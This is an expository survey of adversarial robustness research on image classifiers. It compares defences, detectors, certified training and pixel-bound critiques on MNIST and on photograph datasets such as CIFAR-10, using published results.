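If the network had learned what digits look like, it should also resist changes that are small by other measures. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, tested this on the trained network that Mądry and colleagues had released. They ran many attacks and counted an image as robust only if all of them failed. The table gives accuracy under three separate threat models: a change of at most 0.3 per pixel, an L2 distance of at most 1.5, or at most 12 changed pixels. ABS and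 Binary ABS are Schott, Rauber and colleagues' own classifiers.

| Classifier | No attack | L-infinity, 0.3 | L2, 1.5 | L0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Network on black-and-white inputs | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% |

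Adversarial training made the network less robust to L0 attacks. For half of the images, changing four or fewer pixels was enough to cause a misclassification, compared with nine for the undefended network. An attacker who can turn a black pixel fully white can get past a threshold at 0.3, and training at ε = 0.3 never exposes the network to such a change.

The L2 result has a similar explanation. Turning two black pixels white is an L2 distance of 1.41, while moving all 784 pixels by 0.3 is a distance of 8.4. The network resists most attacks that move every pixel by 0.3, but it is often fooled by changes that have a much smaller L2 distance and are concentrated on fewer pixels.

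Schott and colleagues also claim that the adversarially trained network does little better than one that first turns each image black and white. The median size of the smallest successful L-infinity change supports this, since it is 0.34 for both networks. But when changes are limited to 0.3, the adversarially trained network is 24 points more accurate. Attacks on the black-and-white network must use the grey edges of the strokes, because a change of 0.3 can push a pixel across the cut-off of 0.5 only if the pixel started between 0.2 and 0.8. The adversarially trained network evidently handles these pixels better.

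Mądry and colleagues reported that their network was also quite robust under L2, with good accuracy against PGD at distances as large as 4.5. Schott and colleagues' own version of PGD gave a similar result, with a median distance of 4.8, but an attack that uses only the network's predictions reduced the median to 1.4.

That is a typical sign of gradient masking, and *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) traces it to the thresholds. Below the threshold, brightening a pixel slightly doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction to follow. An attack that doesn't use gradients can make a change large enough to cross the threshold and find the errors PGD misses. The effect was so strong that, when tested with PGD, the network trained on L-infinity changes appeared more robust to L2 changes than a network trained on L2 changes.

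### Classifying a digit by redrawing it

Schott and colleagues wanted a classifier that relies on what a digit looks like. Their "analysis by synthesis" classifier, ABS, contains ten generative models, one for each digit. Each is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to turn a short list of numbers, called a code, into an image of its digit. To classify an image, the program asks how well each model can reproduce it:

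1. For each digit, try 8,000 random codes and keep the one whose drawing is the best match.
2. Improve that code with 50 steps of gradient descent.
3. Score the digit by how close the drawing is to the image, with a penalty for unusual codes.
4. Choose the digit with the best score.

A small change to the image can change these scores only slightly. Suppose the closest drawing of the correct digit is at an L2 distance a from the image, and the closest drawing of any other digit is at a larger distance b. If an attacker moves the image by r, the first distance is at most a + r and the second is at least b − r. If we ignore the penalty for unusual codes, the answer cannot change while r is less than (b − a)/2. With a = 4 and b = 6, for example, no L2 change smaller than 1 can alter the answer.

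A calculation of this kind gave ABS an average guaranteed distance of 0.69 on the test set. The guarantee assumes that the search finds the closest drawing for each digit, which Schott and colleagues consider likely but cannot prove. The attacks needed a median distance of 2.3, so the true distance could be well above 0.69.

ABS also handles confidence differently. With softmax, even a smudge that matches no digit can get a confident answer. To prevent this, ABS adds a constant η to each term:

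p(k) = (exp(α s(k)) + η) / (the sum of the same expression over all ten digits),

where s(k) is the score of digit k and α is a scaling factor. If every score is very low, η dominates and each digit gets a probability close to 10%. Schott and colleagues tested this by starting from random noise and altering it to raise the confidence in a chosen digit to 90%. This produced unrecognisable images that the undefended and adversarially trained networks classified with high confidence. It did not work on ABS. Adding η to an ordinary network gave no improvement, so the generative models appear to be essential.

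Many of the smallest changes that fooled ABS also made sense to a person, because they moved the image towards a shape that could be either the original digit or the one ABS chose. The changes that fooled the adversarially trained network were visible but did not make the image look like another digit.

ABS kept only 8% accuracy under L-infinity changes of 0.3. Binary ABS, which rounds each pixel to black or white before classifying the image, kept 77%, but its L2 accuracy was only 39%. No classifier in the table reaches 40% under all three threat models. ABS is also hard to attack with gradients. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it look more robust than it is, although they designed an attack specifically for it and used several others that need no gradient.

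The rankings also depend on the chosen bound. The adversarially trained network beats Binary ABS at ε = 0.3, the bound it was trained with, but Binary ABS would be clearly ahead at ε = 0.35.

The ABS approach was designed to fix the faults of an MNIST defence, but it was also hard to extend beyond MNIST. When Schott and colleagues tried a preliminary version on CIFAR-10, it classified only 54% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with about 95% for ordinary networks at the time. The researchers say that one simple generative model per class does not scale to complex images or large numbers of classes, and they hope that better generative models will help. A photograph of a dog has far more details to reproduce than a handwritten 7, and most of them have nothing to do with the dog.

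### Detectors that noticed the empty border

Some defences try to detect adversarial examples and reject them instead of classifying them correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten detectors from seven papers and found that two of the detectors had worked on digits for reasons that did not apply to photographs.

The first defence used principal component analysis, which rewrites each image as a weighted sum of 784 fixed patterns. The patterns are ordered by how much of the variation between training images they capture, and the last ones capture almost none. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that adversarial examples put unusually large weights on these last patterns. Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment on MNIST and got the same result.

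They traced the cause to pixels near the border, which are black in almost every digit image. Because these pixels hardly vary, the last patterns consist mainly of them. The last 74 patterns together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training images. An ordinary attack slightly changes every pixel, including those near the border, so the detector was in effect checking whether the border was still black.

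CIFAR-10 photographs fill the whole frame. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same test on them, they found no detectable difference between adversarial examples and ordinary images. An attacker can also easily evade the detector on digits by changing only the earlier patterns and leaving the last ones alone.

In a related defence, Bhagoji and colleagues discarded the later patterns before classification so that an attacker could not use them. Keeping only the first 25 made a fully connected digit network nearly three times as hard to fool, but this improvement looked impressive only because the original network was so weak. The defended network was still less robust and less accurate than almost any undefended convolutional network.

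The second detector, by Feinman and colleagues, compares an input's values in the network's last hidden layer with those of training images that have the same label. It flags the input if the density of training images around it is low. This detected the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST. But on CIFAR-10, the adversarial example had a higher density than the original photograph 80% of the time, so it looked more normal to the detector.

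Even on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner evaded the density detector by adding a penalty for low density to their attack. They had to increase the average L2 change from 2.05 to 3.81, at which point people start to notice it. The detector therefore offered some protection on digits but none on photographs.

Not every defence works better on MNIST than on other images. Another detector by Feinman and colleagues runs the network many times with random units switched off and flags images on which the answers vary. It detected the standard attack even more often on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner had to make nearly five times as large a change to evade it on CIFAR-10 as to fool the network alone, although the change was still too small to see.

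### The advice to test on more than MNIST

Carlini and Wagner concluded that testing a defence only on MNIST is not enough. The defences in their study that had been tested only on MNIST typically failed on CIFAR-10. Some could not produce an accurate classifier, some failed to detect even FGSM examples, and the rest were easier to defeat than the study's other defences. Carlini and Wagner recommended CIFAR-10 as a reasonable second test and expected that researchers would eventually need harder datasets such as ImageNet.

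A year later, Athalye and colleagues went further and left MNIST out whenever a defence also claimed robustness on a larger dataset. This saves effort and prevents a good result on digits from hiding a bad one on photographs, but it can miss faults that appear only on digits. For example, after testing adversarial training on CIFAR-10, they judged that it does not hide gradients, but the digit network made by the same method does hide them from L2 attacks. They did warn that training on L-infinity changes alone gives limited robustness to other kinds of change.

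### The reply: small models made the faults visible

Supporters of MNIST can point out that researchers found these faults quickly. Mądry and colleagues explained the thresholds in the same paper that introduced the defence, because the network was small enough for them to inspect most of its weights. Carlini and Wagner traced the detector's success to the border pixels in the year its inventors presented it. Such a shortcut would be much harder to find in a network with millions of weights and images without an obvious black background. On this view, MNIST is useful because researchers can find out why a defence works and easily expose one that relies on a shortcut.

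The history of the thresholds only partly supports this. Inspecting the filters had suggested a mechanism to Mądry and colleagues, but they still reported strong L2 robustness, which a different attack later disproved. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) examined similar filters in other robust digit networks and found no consistent relation between the number of these filters and gradient masking. Some networks with more of them resisted label-only attacks better than networks with fewer. Researchers could not tell from the weights alone how a network would respond to an attack, even with only 32 filters in the first layer.

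Exposing a shortcut also does not settle whether the method that produced it is any good. Adversarial training sets an objective but does not specify how the network should meet it. On digits, the network learned thresholds. Schmidt and colleagues found that thresholds did not help on CIFAR-10, but adversarial training still produced some robustness there. The 89.3% is a poor guide to how well the method works on photographs, but dismissing the method because of the thresholds would also have been a mistake.

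## The case against pixel bounds as a measure of safety

A harder dataset would expose defences that only work because digits are nearly black and white. Some critics have a more basic objection that also applies to photographs. They argue that a network with no errors inside a pixel bound could still be unsafe, because attackers and weather can change an image by more than the bound allows. If the bound is wide enough to turn one digit into another, a proof of robustness can even guarantee that the network misclassifies the changed digit.

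### What real attackers can do

Most papers on defences assume that the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it by a limited amount. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found these rules in more than fifty papers, many of which present the problem as one of security. They asked which real attackers would have to follow these rules, and sorted attackers by what they are free to submit.

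| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given image with changes that nobody can notice | None found |
| A given image with any change that keeps its content | Streaming a boxing match illegally past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks ordinary to people nearby | A disguise that gets past a face-recognition camera and a guard |
| Anything that carries a certain message or function | Spam, or malware that still has to run |
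| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

A small pixel bound most closely matches the first row of the table, the only row without a real example. The attackers in the other rows can make obvious changes. For example, people watching a pirated boxing match will tolerate a picture that has been cropped or filmed from a television screen, and either change alters many pixels by far more than a typical ε.

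Papers on defences often use the example of a stop sign altered to fool self-driving cars. Altering a sign subtly takes expertise, and it may not work on the system in the car. Knocking the sign over is easier and always works. The wind also blows signs down, so designers already have to make cars safe when a sign is missing or misread. A classifier that resists tiny changes to an image does not make a car safe in those cases.

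An attacker may not need to alter an image at all. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary images and hopes that the classifier gets one wrong. The certified network that Tjeng and colleagues tested at ε = 0.3 misclassifies 11.40% of unaltered digits, so this attacker would need about nine tries on average. That network was trained for robustness, but it is weaker against this attack than the undefended network that Hummel and colleagues attacked, which misclassifies 1.37% and would take about 73 tries.

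Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the adversarially trained digit network that Mądry and colleagues had released. Their attack could set background pixels to any value but could not change the strokes or the pixels within two steps of them. The digits stayed readable, and the network's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which used no knowledge of the network, drew a line across the digit at a random angle and needed a median of six tries to cause an error. The network's 89.3% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.3 did not reveal either weakness.

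Goodfellow, who co-wrote this critique and had earlier introduced FGSM, disagrees with part of it. In a passage under his own name, he argues that an ordinary test set does not represent real use either, since it assumes attackers are never present. He also thinks the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. He would choose between networks by estimating how often attacks will occur.

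The adversarially trained digit network does well on this test. Adversarial training lowered its accuracy on unaltered digits by 0.4 points and raised its accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.3 by 89.2 points. If all errors are equally serious, the training is worthwhile once such attacks make up about 0.45% of inputs. But this calculation only helps a designer who expects attackers to use FGSM or something like it, an assumption that Gilmer and colleagues question.

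### When the bound contains a different digit

A proof that a network's answer stays the same within the bound is reassuring only if the correct answer stays the same too. A network has "excessive invariance" if it keeps its answer when a change to the image changes the correct answer.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made digits of this kind without using any classifier. To turn a 1 into a 7, for example, their program follows three steps:

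1. Take training images of 7s and make many versions of each, rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to six pixels, sheared or resized.
2. Choose the version closest to the 1.
3. Move every pixel of the 1 towards the matching pixel of the 7, by at most ε.

At ε = 0.4, an attack on an image of a 1 can raise black pixels to 0.4, which is enough to draw a visible grey bar where a 7 would have one. A filter that sets every pixel value up to 0.4 to zero would delete the bar, so the model's later layers would still receive a 1.

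One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand, using an image editor that enforced the bound. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. They all agreed on 98 out of 100 unaltered digits. The table shows how often the changes led people to see a different digit.

| ε | Altered by the program | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

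The 21% may be too high. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, also gives 21% as the success rate, but reports that people agreed on a new digit for only 14 of the 100 images and agreed that the digit had not changed for 74. The program therefore fails to change most digits at ε = 0.3, while a person with an image editor can change nearly all of them at 0.4.

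Tramèr and colleagues then tested a published network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. Of the 100 images that the program had altered at that bound, the network gave 96% their original label but agreed with people on only 63%. It agreed with people on 12% of the 50 handmade images. The proof is mathematically correct, but it guarantees the original label, which was no longer right for many of these images.

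Weaker evidence suggests that training for robustness makes the problem worse. Of the images at ε = 0.3 that people saw as a new digit, an undefended network matched their label on 33% and the adversarially trained network on none. But there were only about 21 such images, and in the earlier version of the study the undefended network also matched none. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with increasing values of ε, and those trained with larger values matched people's labels less often.

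A network can miss pixel changes that turn one digit into another and still score well on the ordinary test set, because MNIST has no digits altered this way. Its images are uniform enough for crude features to predict the label. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and is hard to disturb at ε = 0.4, but it doesn't make a digit an 8. Training on rotated and shifted digits made networks agree with people more often about the altered digits, but networks trained to resist large changes still agreed less often than an undefended network.

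A smaller ε avoids most of these label changes but also excludes many harmless changes to the image. Shifting a whole digit by one pixel can turn black pixels white along the edges of its strokes, although a person would hardly notice. No value of ε allows this shift but excludes the grey bar that turns a 1 into a 7.

Changing the distance measure would not easily solve this. Under an ideal measure, any image of a 1 would be closer to every other 1 than to any other digit. Tramèr and colleagues point out that anyone with such a measure could classify digits perfectly by comparing each image with one example of each digit. Finding the measure is therefore as hard as classifying the digits.

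The problem also affects photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite an experiment in which a change of 16/255, twice the common bound of 8/255, made a photograph of a cat look like a patterned shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class. They say the problem is mostly hidden on photographs for now because nobody can train networks that resist large changes to them.

### Fog, blur and other common corruptions

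Many changes to an image happen without an attacker. *MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) applies 15 corruptions to the MNIST test set. Seven are two kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, fog, extra brightness and splotches. Four shear, resize, rotate or shift the digit. Three add a dotted line, a zigzag or a stripe in which black and white are swapped, and the last keeps only the outlines of the strokes.

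They tested six classifiers. One was an undefended convolutional network. Three were adversarially trained, two with PGD and one with a method that also uses a generative network. The other two were ABS, which classifies a digit by redrawing it, and a capsule network, which groups its units to represent parts of an object. The table gives error rates calculated from the published accuracies.

| Classifier | Unaltered | Average of 15 corruptions | Brightness | Fog | Outlines only |
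|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.8% | 9.3% | 2.7% | 8.3% | 32.8% |
| Adversarially trained, first design | 1.6% | 21.2% | 55.4% | 34.8% | 20.2% |
| Adversarially trained, second design | 1.6% | 22.5% | 89.6% | 49.9% | 19.5% |
| Second design, with a generative network | 1.1% | 20.0% | 69.0% | 37.7% | 17.4% |
| Capsule network | 0.6% | 23.9% | 80.3% | 83.7% | 21.5% |
| ABS | 1.0% | 18.6% | 1.9% | 47.9% | 37.2% |

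All five defences did worse on average than the undefended network, and the adversarially trained ones made more than twice as many errors. The published averages are slightly lower because they also count the unaltered images.

Mu and Gilmer connect the results to the thresholds that models learn from adversarial training on digits. Brightening the whole image can push the black background past the threshold, which would explain the high error rates for brightness. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the capsule network was not adversarially trained and still misclassified 80.3% of the brightened images.

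However, the adversarially trained networks did better than the undefended one on digits reduced to outlines, and two of the three also did better on shifted digits. The undefended network made the most errors on shifted digits, misclassifying 43.7% of them.

These error rates do not predict how often a system would fail in use, because Mu and Gilmer chose 15 of 31 corruptions and set their strength so that convolutional networks would struggle while people could still read the digits. They checked readability themselves, without running a labelling study. The comparison between networks is more informative, because every network received the same images. It shows that higher accuracy under PGD can come with more errors under ordinary conditions, at least on digits. Mu and Gilmer also note that adversarial training improves accuracy on a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, so the harm may not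 carry over to photographs.

### Why researchers still use pixel bounds

A supporter of pixel bounds can accept most of this criticism without claiming that robustness at a small ε is sufficient for safety. If a change is too small to alter what an image shows, a classifier that changes its correct answer has made a mistake, so a classifier that is right on every readable image must be robust at a small ε. This requirement doesn't hold at large bounds, where some changes alter the digit and a good classifier should change its answer.

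Pixel bounds are convenient because nobody has to label the altered images. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and his co-authors intended pixel bounds as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that solving it would help with other problems. By 2018 the best solutions did not seem to help with those problems. Goodfellow still defends the work as basic research that may later be useful for security.

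Tjeng and colleagues, who built a verifier, write that finding a set of changes that matches human perception is still an important open problem. Their verifier can also work without a pixel bound, on other sets of changes such as some kinds of blur, as long as linear inequalities can describe the permitted images.

### Bounds on rotation, brightness and blur

Instead of limiting each pixel, a "semantic" bound limits a few quantities that describe a real change, such as an angle or a level of brightness. Changing brightness and contrast turns each pixel x into

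x′ = αx + β,

where α and β are the same for the whole image. A verifier can treat α and β as the inputs and put this formula in front of the network as an extra linear layer. It then has two unknowns instead of 784. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, every black pixel rises to 0.4, as far as the largest pixel bound above allows. But the whole background rises together, so no grey bar appears and a 1 still looks like a 1.

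*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) was an early attempt to check models against such changes. Its method covers 12 transformations, including blurring and rotation, in time that grows only polynomially with image size. It checks a finite number of settings, whereas later methods cover every angle in a range.

Covering a whole range of rotations is harder than covering a range of brightness changes. As a digit turns, its pixels fall between the points of the grid, so the program has to average neighbouring pixels to get the value at each point. As the angle changes, that value follows a curve with kinks. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, enclose this curve between straight segments. They fit the segments to the values at a sample of angles, then move them outwards until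 a search proves that no angle in the range gives a value outside them.

In a test of a 10-degree rotation on 50 MNIST images and a small convolutional network, the verifier certified 20% of the images with a single line on each side of the curve. With two segments on each side, it certified 48% and left the other 52% undecided. On another digit network, it certified 92.9% of the images with a 30-degree range divided into ten pieces. Dividing the range tightens the bounds, but the verifier has to run again for each piece.

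More recent work applies the idea to larger systems. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations (2025)* covers scenes in which several objects move or change shape at once. According to the paper, encoding such changes as extra network layers often gives bounds too loose to be useful. In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) verified part of a system that detects wildfires in infrared images taken from aircraft.

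They first asked whether a stronger fire signal could make the detector less confident. They took a recorded background, added a fire pattern multiplied by α, and required that confidence never fall below its level at α = 1. Only α varied, and the verifiers solved every query in under five minutes. The guarantee still allows confidence to rise and then fall part of the way back as the signal gets stronger, and each proof covers only one background and fire pattern.

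The second question was whether the detector would still raise an alarm for every permitted combination of blur, signal strength and position within a pixel. Only four numbers vary, but the queries were much harder. The sensor manufacturer's blur function also uses operations that verifiers cannot handle, so Refaeli and colleagues replaced it with a neural network that imitates it. A proof about the imitation holds for the real blur function only if it also allows for any difference between the two.

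A generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into an image, can produce changes that have no simple formula. The competition problems with slanted digits use one. *Interpretable but Fragile? (2026)* uses randomised smoothing to certify that a classifier's majority answer stays the same when those numbers change by a limited distance. Like the proofs for slanted digits, this guarantee covers only images the generator can produce. The distance is also hard to interpret, because the same change in the numbers might slightly slant a digit in one generator but turn it into a different digit in another.

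Semantic bounds can also be too wide. Rotating a 6 by 180 degrees makes it look like a 9, so a network proved robust to every rotation would have to misclassify one of them. Someone still has to decide which changes preserve the label and how large each change can be.

They also have to think of every relevant change in advance, because robustness to one may not help with another. Mu and Gilmer tested this by training their undefended network on 30 of the 31 corruptions and testing it on the one left out. This raised average accuracy across all the corruptions only from 90.4% to 91.7%. When the training included the corruption under test, accuracy reached about 98%.

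## Do defences work as well on photographs?

Adversarial training and certified training make networks more robust on photographs as well as on digits. But the trained networks are much less robust on photographs, even when the attacker may change each pixel by only a tenth as much. Researchers disagree about how much of the difference is due to a shortage of training data, to the grey pixels in photographs, and to attacks that change what a picture shows.

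### Accuracy by method and dataset

In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) used the same seven-layer convolutional design on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. For each dataset, they trained one network adversarially and another with a form of certified training, so the results are easy to compare.

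In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reported the table's two older figures for accuracy under attack, which *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) cites. The 74% comes from a far larger training run in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The 2017 work used the PGD attack, while the 2024 work used AutoAttack.

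| Method | Dataset | ε | Unaltered images | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 2017 | MNIST | 0.3 | 98.8% | 89.3% | – |
| Adversarial training, 2017 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | – | 45.8% | – |
| Adversarial training, large scale, 2024 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | – | 74% | – |
| Adversarial training, seven layers, 2026 | MNIST | 0.3 | 99.43% | 93.83% | – |
| Adversarial training, seven layers, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | – |
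| Adversarial training, seven layers, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | – |
| Adversarial training, seven layers, 2026 | TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 46.78% | 33.16% | – |
| Certified training, seven layers, 2026 | MNIST | 0.3 | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| Certified training, seven layers, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Certified training, seven layers, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
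| Certified training, seven layers, 2026 | TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

On MNIST at ε = 0.3, certified training now guarantees 93.98% accuracy, which is higher than the 2017 network's accuracy under its strongest attack. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the same method guarantees 35.84%. A better verifier could not raise that figure much, because the network classifies only 36.69% of the photographs correctly under AutoAttack.

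Much of the shortfall comes from ordinary classification errors. Of the CIFAR-10 photographs without a certificate at 8/255, the network misclassifies 72% even when they are unaltered, compared with 19% of the MNIST digits without a certificate. But robustness itself is also lower on the photographs. Among the images that each network classifies correctly when unaltered, 67% of the photographs have a certificate, compared with 95% of the digits.

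Adversarial training works on photographs as well as digits. Melis and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to copy an adversarially trained one, using only unaltered photographs. The copy classified 81.32% of unaltered photographs correctly, but only 0.52% under AutoAttack at 8/255. When they instead altered each photograph with PGD and trained the copy to give the answer that the original network gave to the unaltered version, its accuracy under the same attack was 41.64%. Training on adversarial examples therefore improves robustness on photographs as it does on digits, and PGD generates the examples by the same steps for both. Detectors that relied on MNIST's black border did not have similar success on photographs, and neither did hand-built thresholds.

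Certified training compares well with adversarial training on digits but not on photographs. On digits at ε = 0.3, the network with certified training does slightly better under attack than the adversarially trained one and loses only 0.58 points on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it does 5.3 points worse under attack and loses almost 20 points on unaltered photographs. Someone who had seen only the digit results could reasonably conclude that adversarial training was no longer needed. Adversarial training does still have a drawback on every dataset, because verifiers tend to time out on the networks it produces.

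### Whether the best method on digits is the best on photographs

Researchers who test on MNIST are often less interested in the percentages than in which method wins. Six forms of certified training have results on all three datasets:

- IBP (interval bound propagation) minimises the worst loss that interval arithmetic allows.
- SABR calculates the intervals over a smaller region around an adversarial example.
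- TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest. A variant called STAPS also shrinks the region.
- MTL-IBP minimises a weighted sum of the loss under PGD and the interval loss.
- AD-CERT, the method that Melis and colleagues introduced, replaces the PGD part of that sum with a comparison to an adversarially trained "teacher" network.
- SortNet is a different kind of network, built so that its outputs cannot change faster than its inputs.

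SABR, TAPS, MTL-IBP and AD-CERT no longer minimise a true upper limit on the worst-case loss. This does not weaken their certificates, because a verifier checks the trained network separately.

AD-CERT also trains the network towards a finite lead for the correct class over another class, rather than rewarding an ever larger one. The target is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probabilities for the two classes. If the teacher gives 90% to a 7 and 5% to a 1, the target lead is ln 18, or about 2.9.

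Melis and colleagues list these certified accuracies:

| Method | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 93.98% | 35.84% | 28.19% |
| TAPS or STAPS | 93.95% | 35.25% | 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP | 93.90% | 35.41% | 27.73% |
| IBP | 93.80% | 35.28% | 19.82% |
| SABR | 93.68% | 35.34% | 20.96% |
| SortNet | 93.40% | 40.39% | 18.18% |

The methods rank in nearly the same order on MNIST and TinyImageNet, with only two pairs of neighbours swapped. The MNIST ranking is a poor guide to CIFAR-10, where SortNet moves from last to first and leads by more than four points. A team choosing one method for CIFAR-10 by its MNIST results would therefore have rejected the best one. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also describes networks of SortNet's general type as the undisputed leaders at that CIFAR-10 setting.

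The match with TinyImageNet may also be weaker than it looks. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) gave four methods the same budget of 300 tuning trials per benchmark and compared them across the whole trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy. With this tuning, SABR did about as well as MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet, although it is almost seven points behind in the table. The ranking in that column therefore partly reflects how much each method was tuned.

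Kaulen and colleagues also found that the best method depends on the bound. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, only SABR and MTL-IBP produced networks that no other method beat on both measures. At 8/255, all four methods did, including plain IBP, the oldest. Progress at this larger bound has stalled. Researchers in this field commonly tune on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate photographs instead, the results were worse in every case they tried.

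The differences on MNIST are too small to support a ranking. First and last place are 0.58 percentage points apart, or 58 of the 10,000 test images, and AD-CERT leads TAPS by three images.

### More training data

Schmidt and colleagues found that adversarial training on photographs made a network robust mainly on the images it had trained on. Under attack, their CIFAR-10 network classified nearly all its training photographs correctly, but only 47% of the test photographs. It classified about 87% of the test photographs correctly when they were unaltered. On MNIST, accuracy under attack was around 90% on the test images and not much higher on the training images.

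This fits their proof that, in a model with Gaussian noise, the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly with ε²√d for images of d values. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values and an MNIST digit has 784, so √d is about twice as large for the photograph. But ε² is about 91 times as large at the 0.3 used for MNIST as at the 8/255 used for CIFAR-10. If the contrast between classes were the same, the formula alone would make digits the harder case, but it doesn't hold for digits because thresholds work on them.

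The proof needs only one fixed change per class, which is added to every image of that class and does not have to be adapted to the trained network. A network trained on too little data can therefore be vulnerable to a small systematic shift in its images, as well as to an attacker who studies its weights.

Later results support the idea that data matters. In 2024, the best CIFAR-10 result on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of accuracy under AutoAttack, was 71% at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues raised this to 74% with 300 million synthetic photographs, compared with the 50,000 real ones in CIFAR-10's training set. They still used adversarial training with a ten-step PGD attack. The seven-layer network from 2026 reaches only 41.99% at the same bound, so size and data probably account for much of the improvement since 2017.

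To find out how far this could go, they trained eight sizes of network, with 6 to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million synthetic photographs of varying quality. They then fitted a formula of the form

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of photographs, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. Poorer synthetic photographs raise both B and E.

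The fitted formula predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited data. The best network in the study took a little over 10²¹, so the prediction extends to about a billion times more computation than was tested, and the exact ceiling is very uncertain. The slow growth in accuracy within the tested range is better supported, and it is enough to show that closing the gap by adding data would take a great deal of computation.

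### Attack images that also fool people

Some of the remaining errors may count as errors only because the attack made the photograph's original label wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the photographs that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network. In one case, people no longer agreed that the picture showed a horse. From this small study, the researchers estimate that the original label is wrong for about 10% of the attacked photographs, and that people would also score about 90% on them.

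The problem that Tramèr and colleagues found on digits therefore also appears on photographs at 8/255. On this evidence, about 90% is a better benchmark for the 74% score than 100%. The human score and the formula's ceiling may agree so closely partly by luck, since the first comes from a small survey and the second from a very long extrapolation.

The same correction makes the digit results look less impressive. At ε = 0.3, Jacobsen and colleagues' program changed the true digit in 14 of 100 images. If that rate is representative, a network certified on 94% of the test images must be certified on at least 8% where an attacker can change the true digit, so a higher certified accuracy at this bound is not necessarily an improvement.

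### Grey pixels

Ding and colleagues asked whether the pixel values alone could explain the gap, with the task unchanged. They started with an artificial example in which every pixel is a random value between 0 and 1.

Suppose that an image's class depends only on whether its first pixel is above 0.5. The best classifier makes no mistakes on unaltered images. An attacker with ε = 0.1 succeeds only if that pixel is between 0.4 and 0.6, which is true of 20% of images.

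If the images are now rearranged one-to-one so that the class depends on whether the average of all the pixels is above 0.5, the best classifier still makes no mistakes, but robustness almost disappears. The average of 784 random values is almost always close to 0.5, and an attacker can shift every pixel at once. By Ding and colleagues' bound, the attack now succeeds on at least 96.8% of images.

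A similar effect appeared on real digits. Certified training on MNIST images with every pixel rounded to black or white produced a network with 97.65% accuracy on unaltered images and a certified error of 3.00%. On the original digits, which people would find just as easy to read, the same method left a certified error of 37.70%. That is close to the 35.03% that earlier proofs gave at ε = 0.3, so the perturbation bound was probably the same.

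But the grey edges of the strokes cannot explain all of that difference. AD-CERT reduces the error on the original digits to 6.02% at ε = 0.3. If the bounds match, most of the gap in 2019 came from a weakness in the training method, and better training has since removed it.

Ding and colleagues then changed the pixel values gradually. They smoothed MNIST by averaging neighbouring pixels and keeping the brighter of the old and new values, which gives the strokes soft grey borders. For CIFAR-10 they did the reverse with a "saturation" formula,

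new value = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p).

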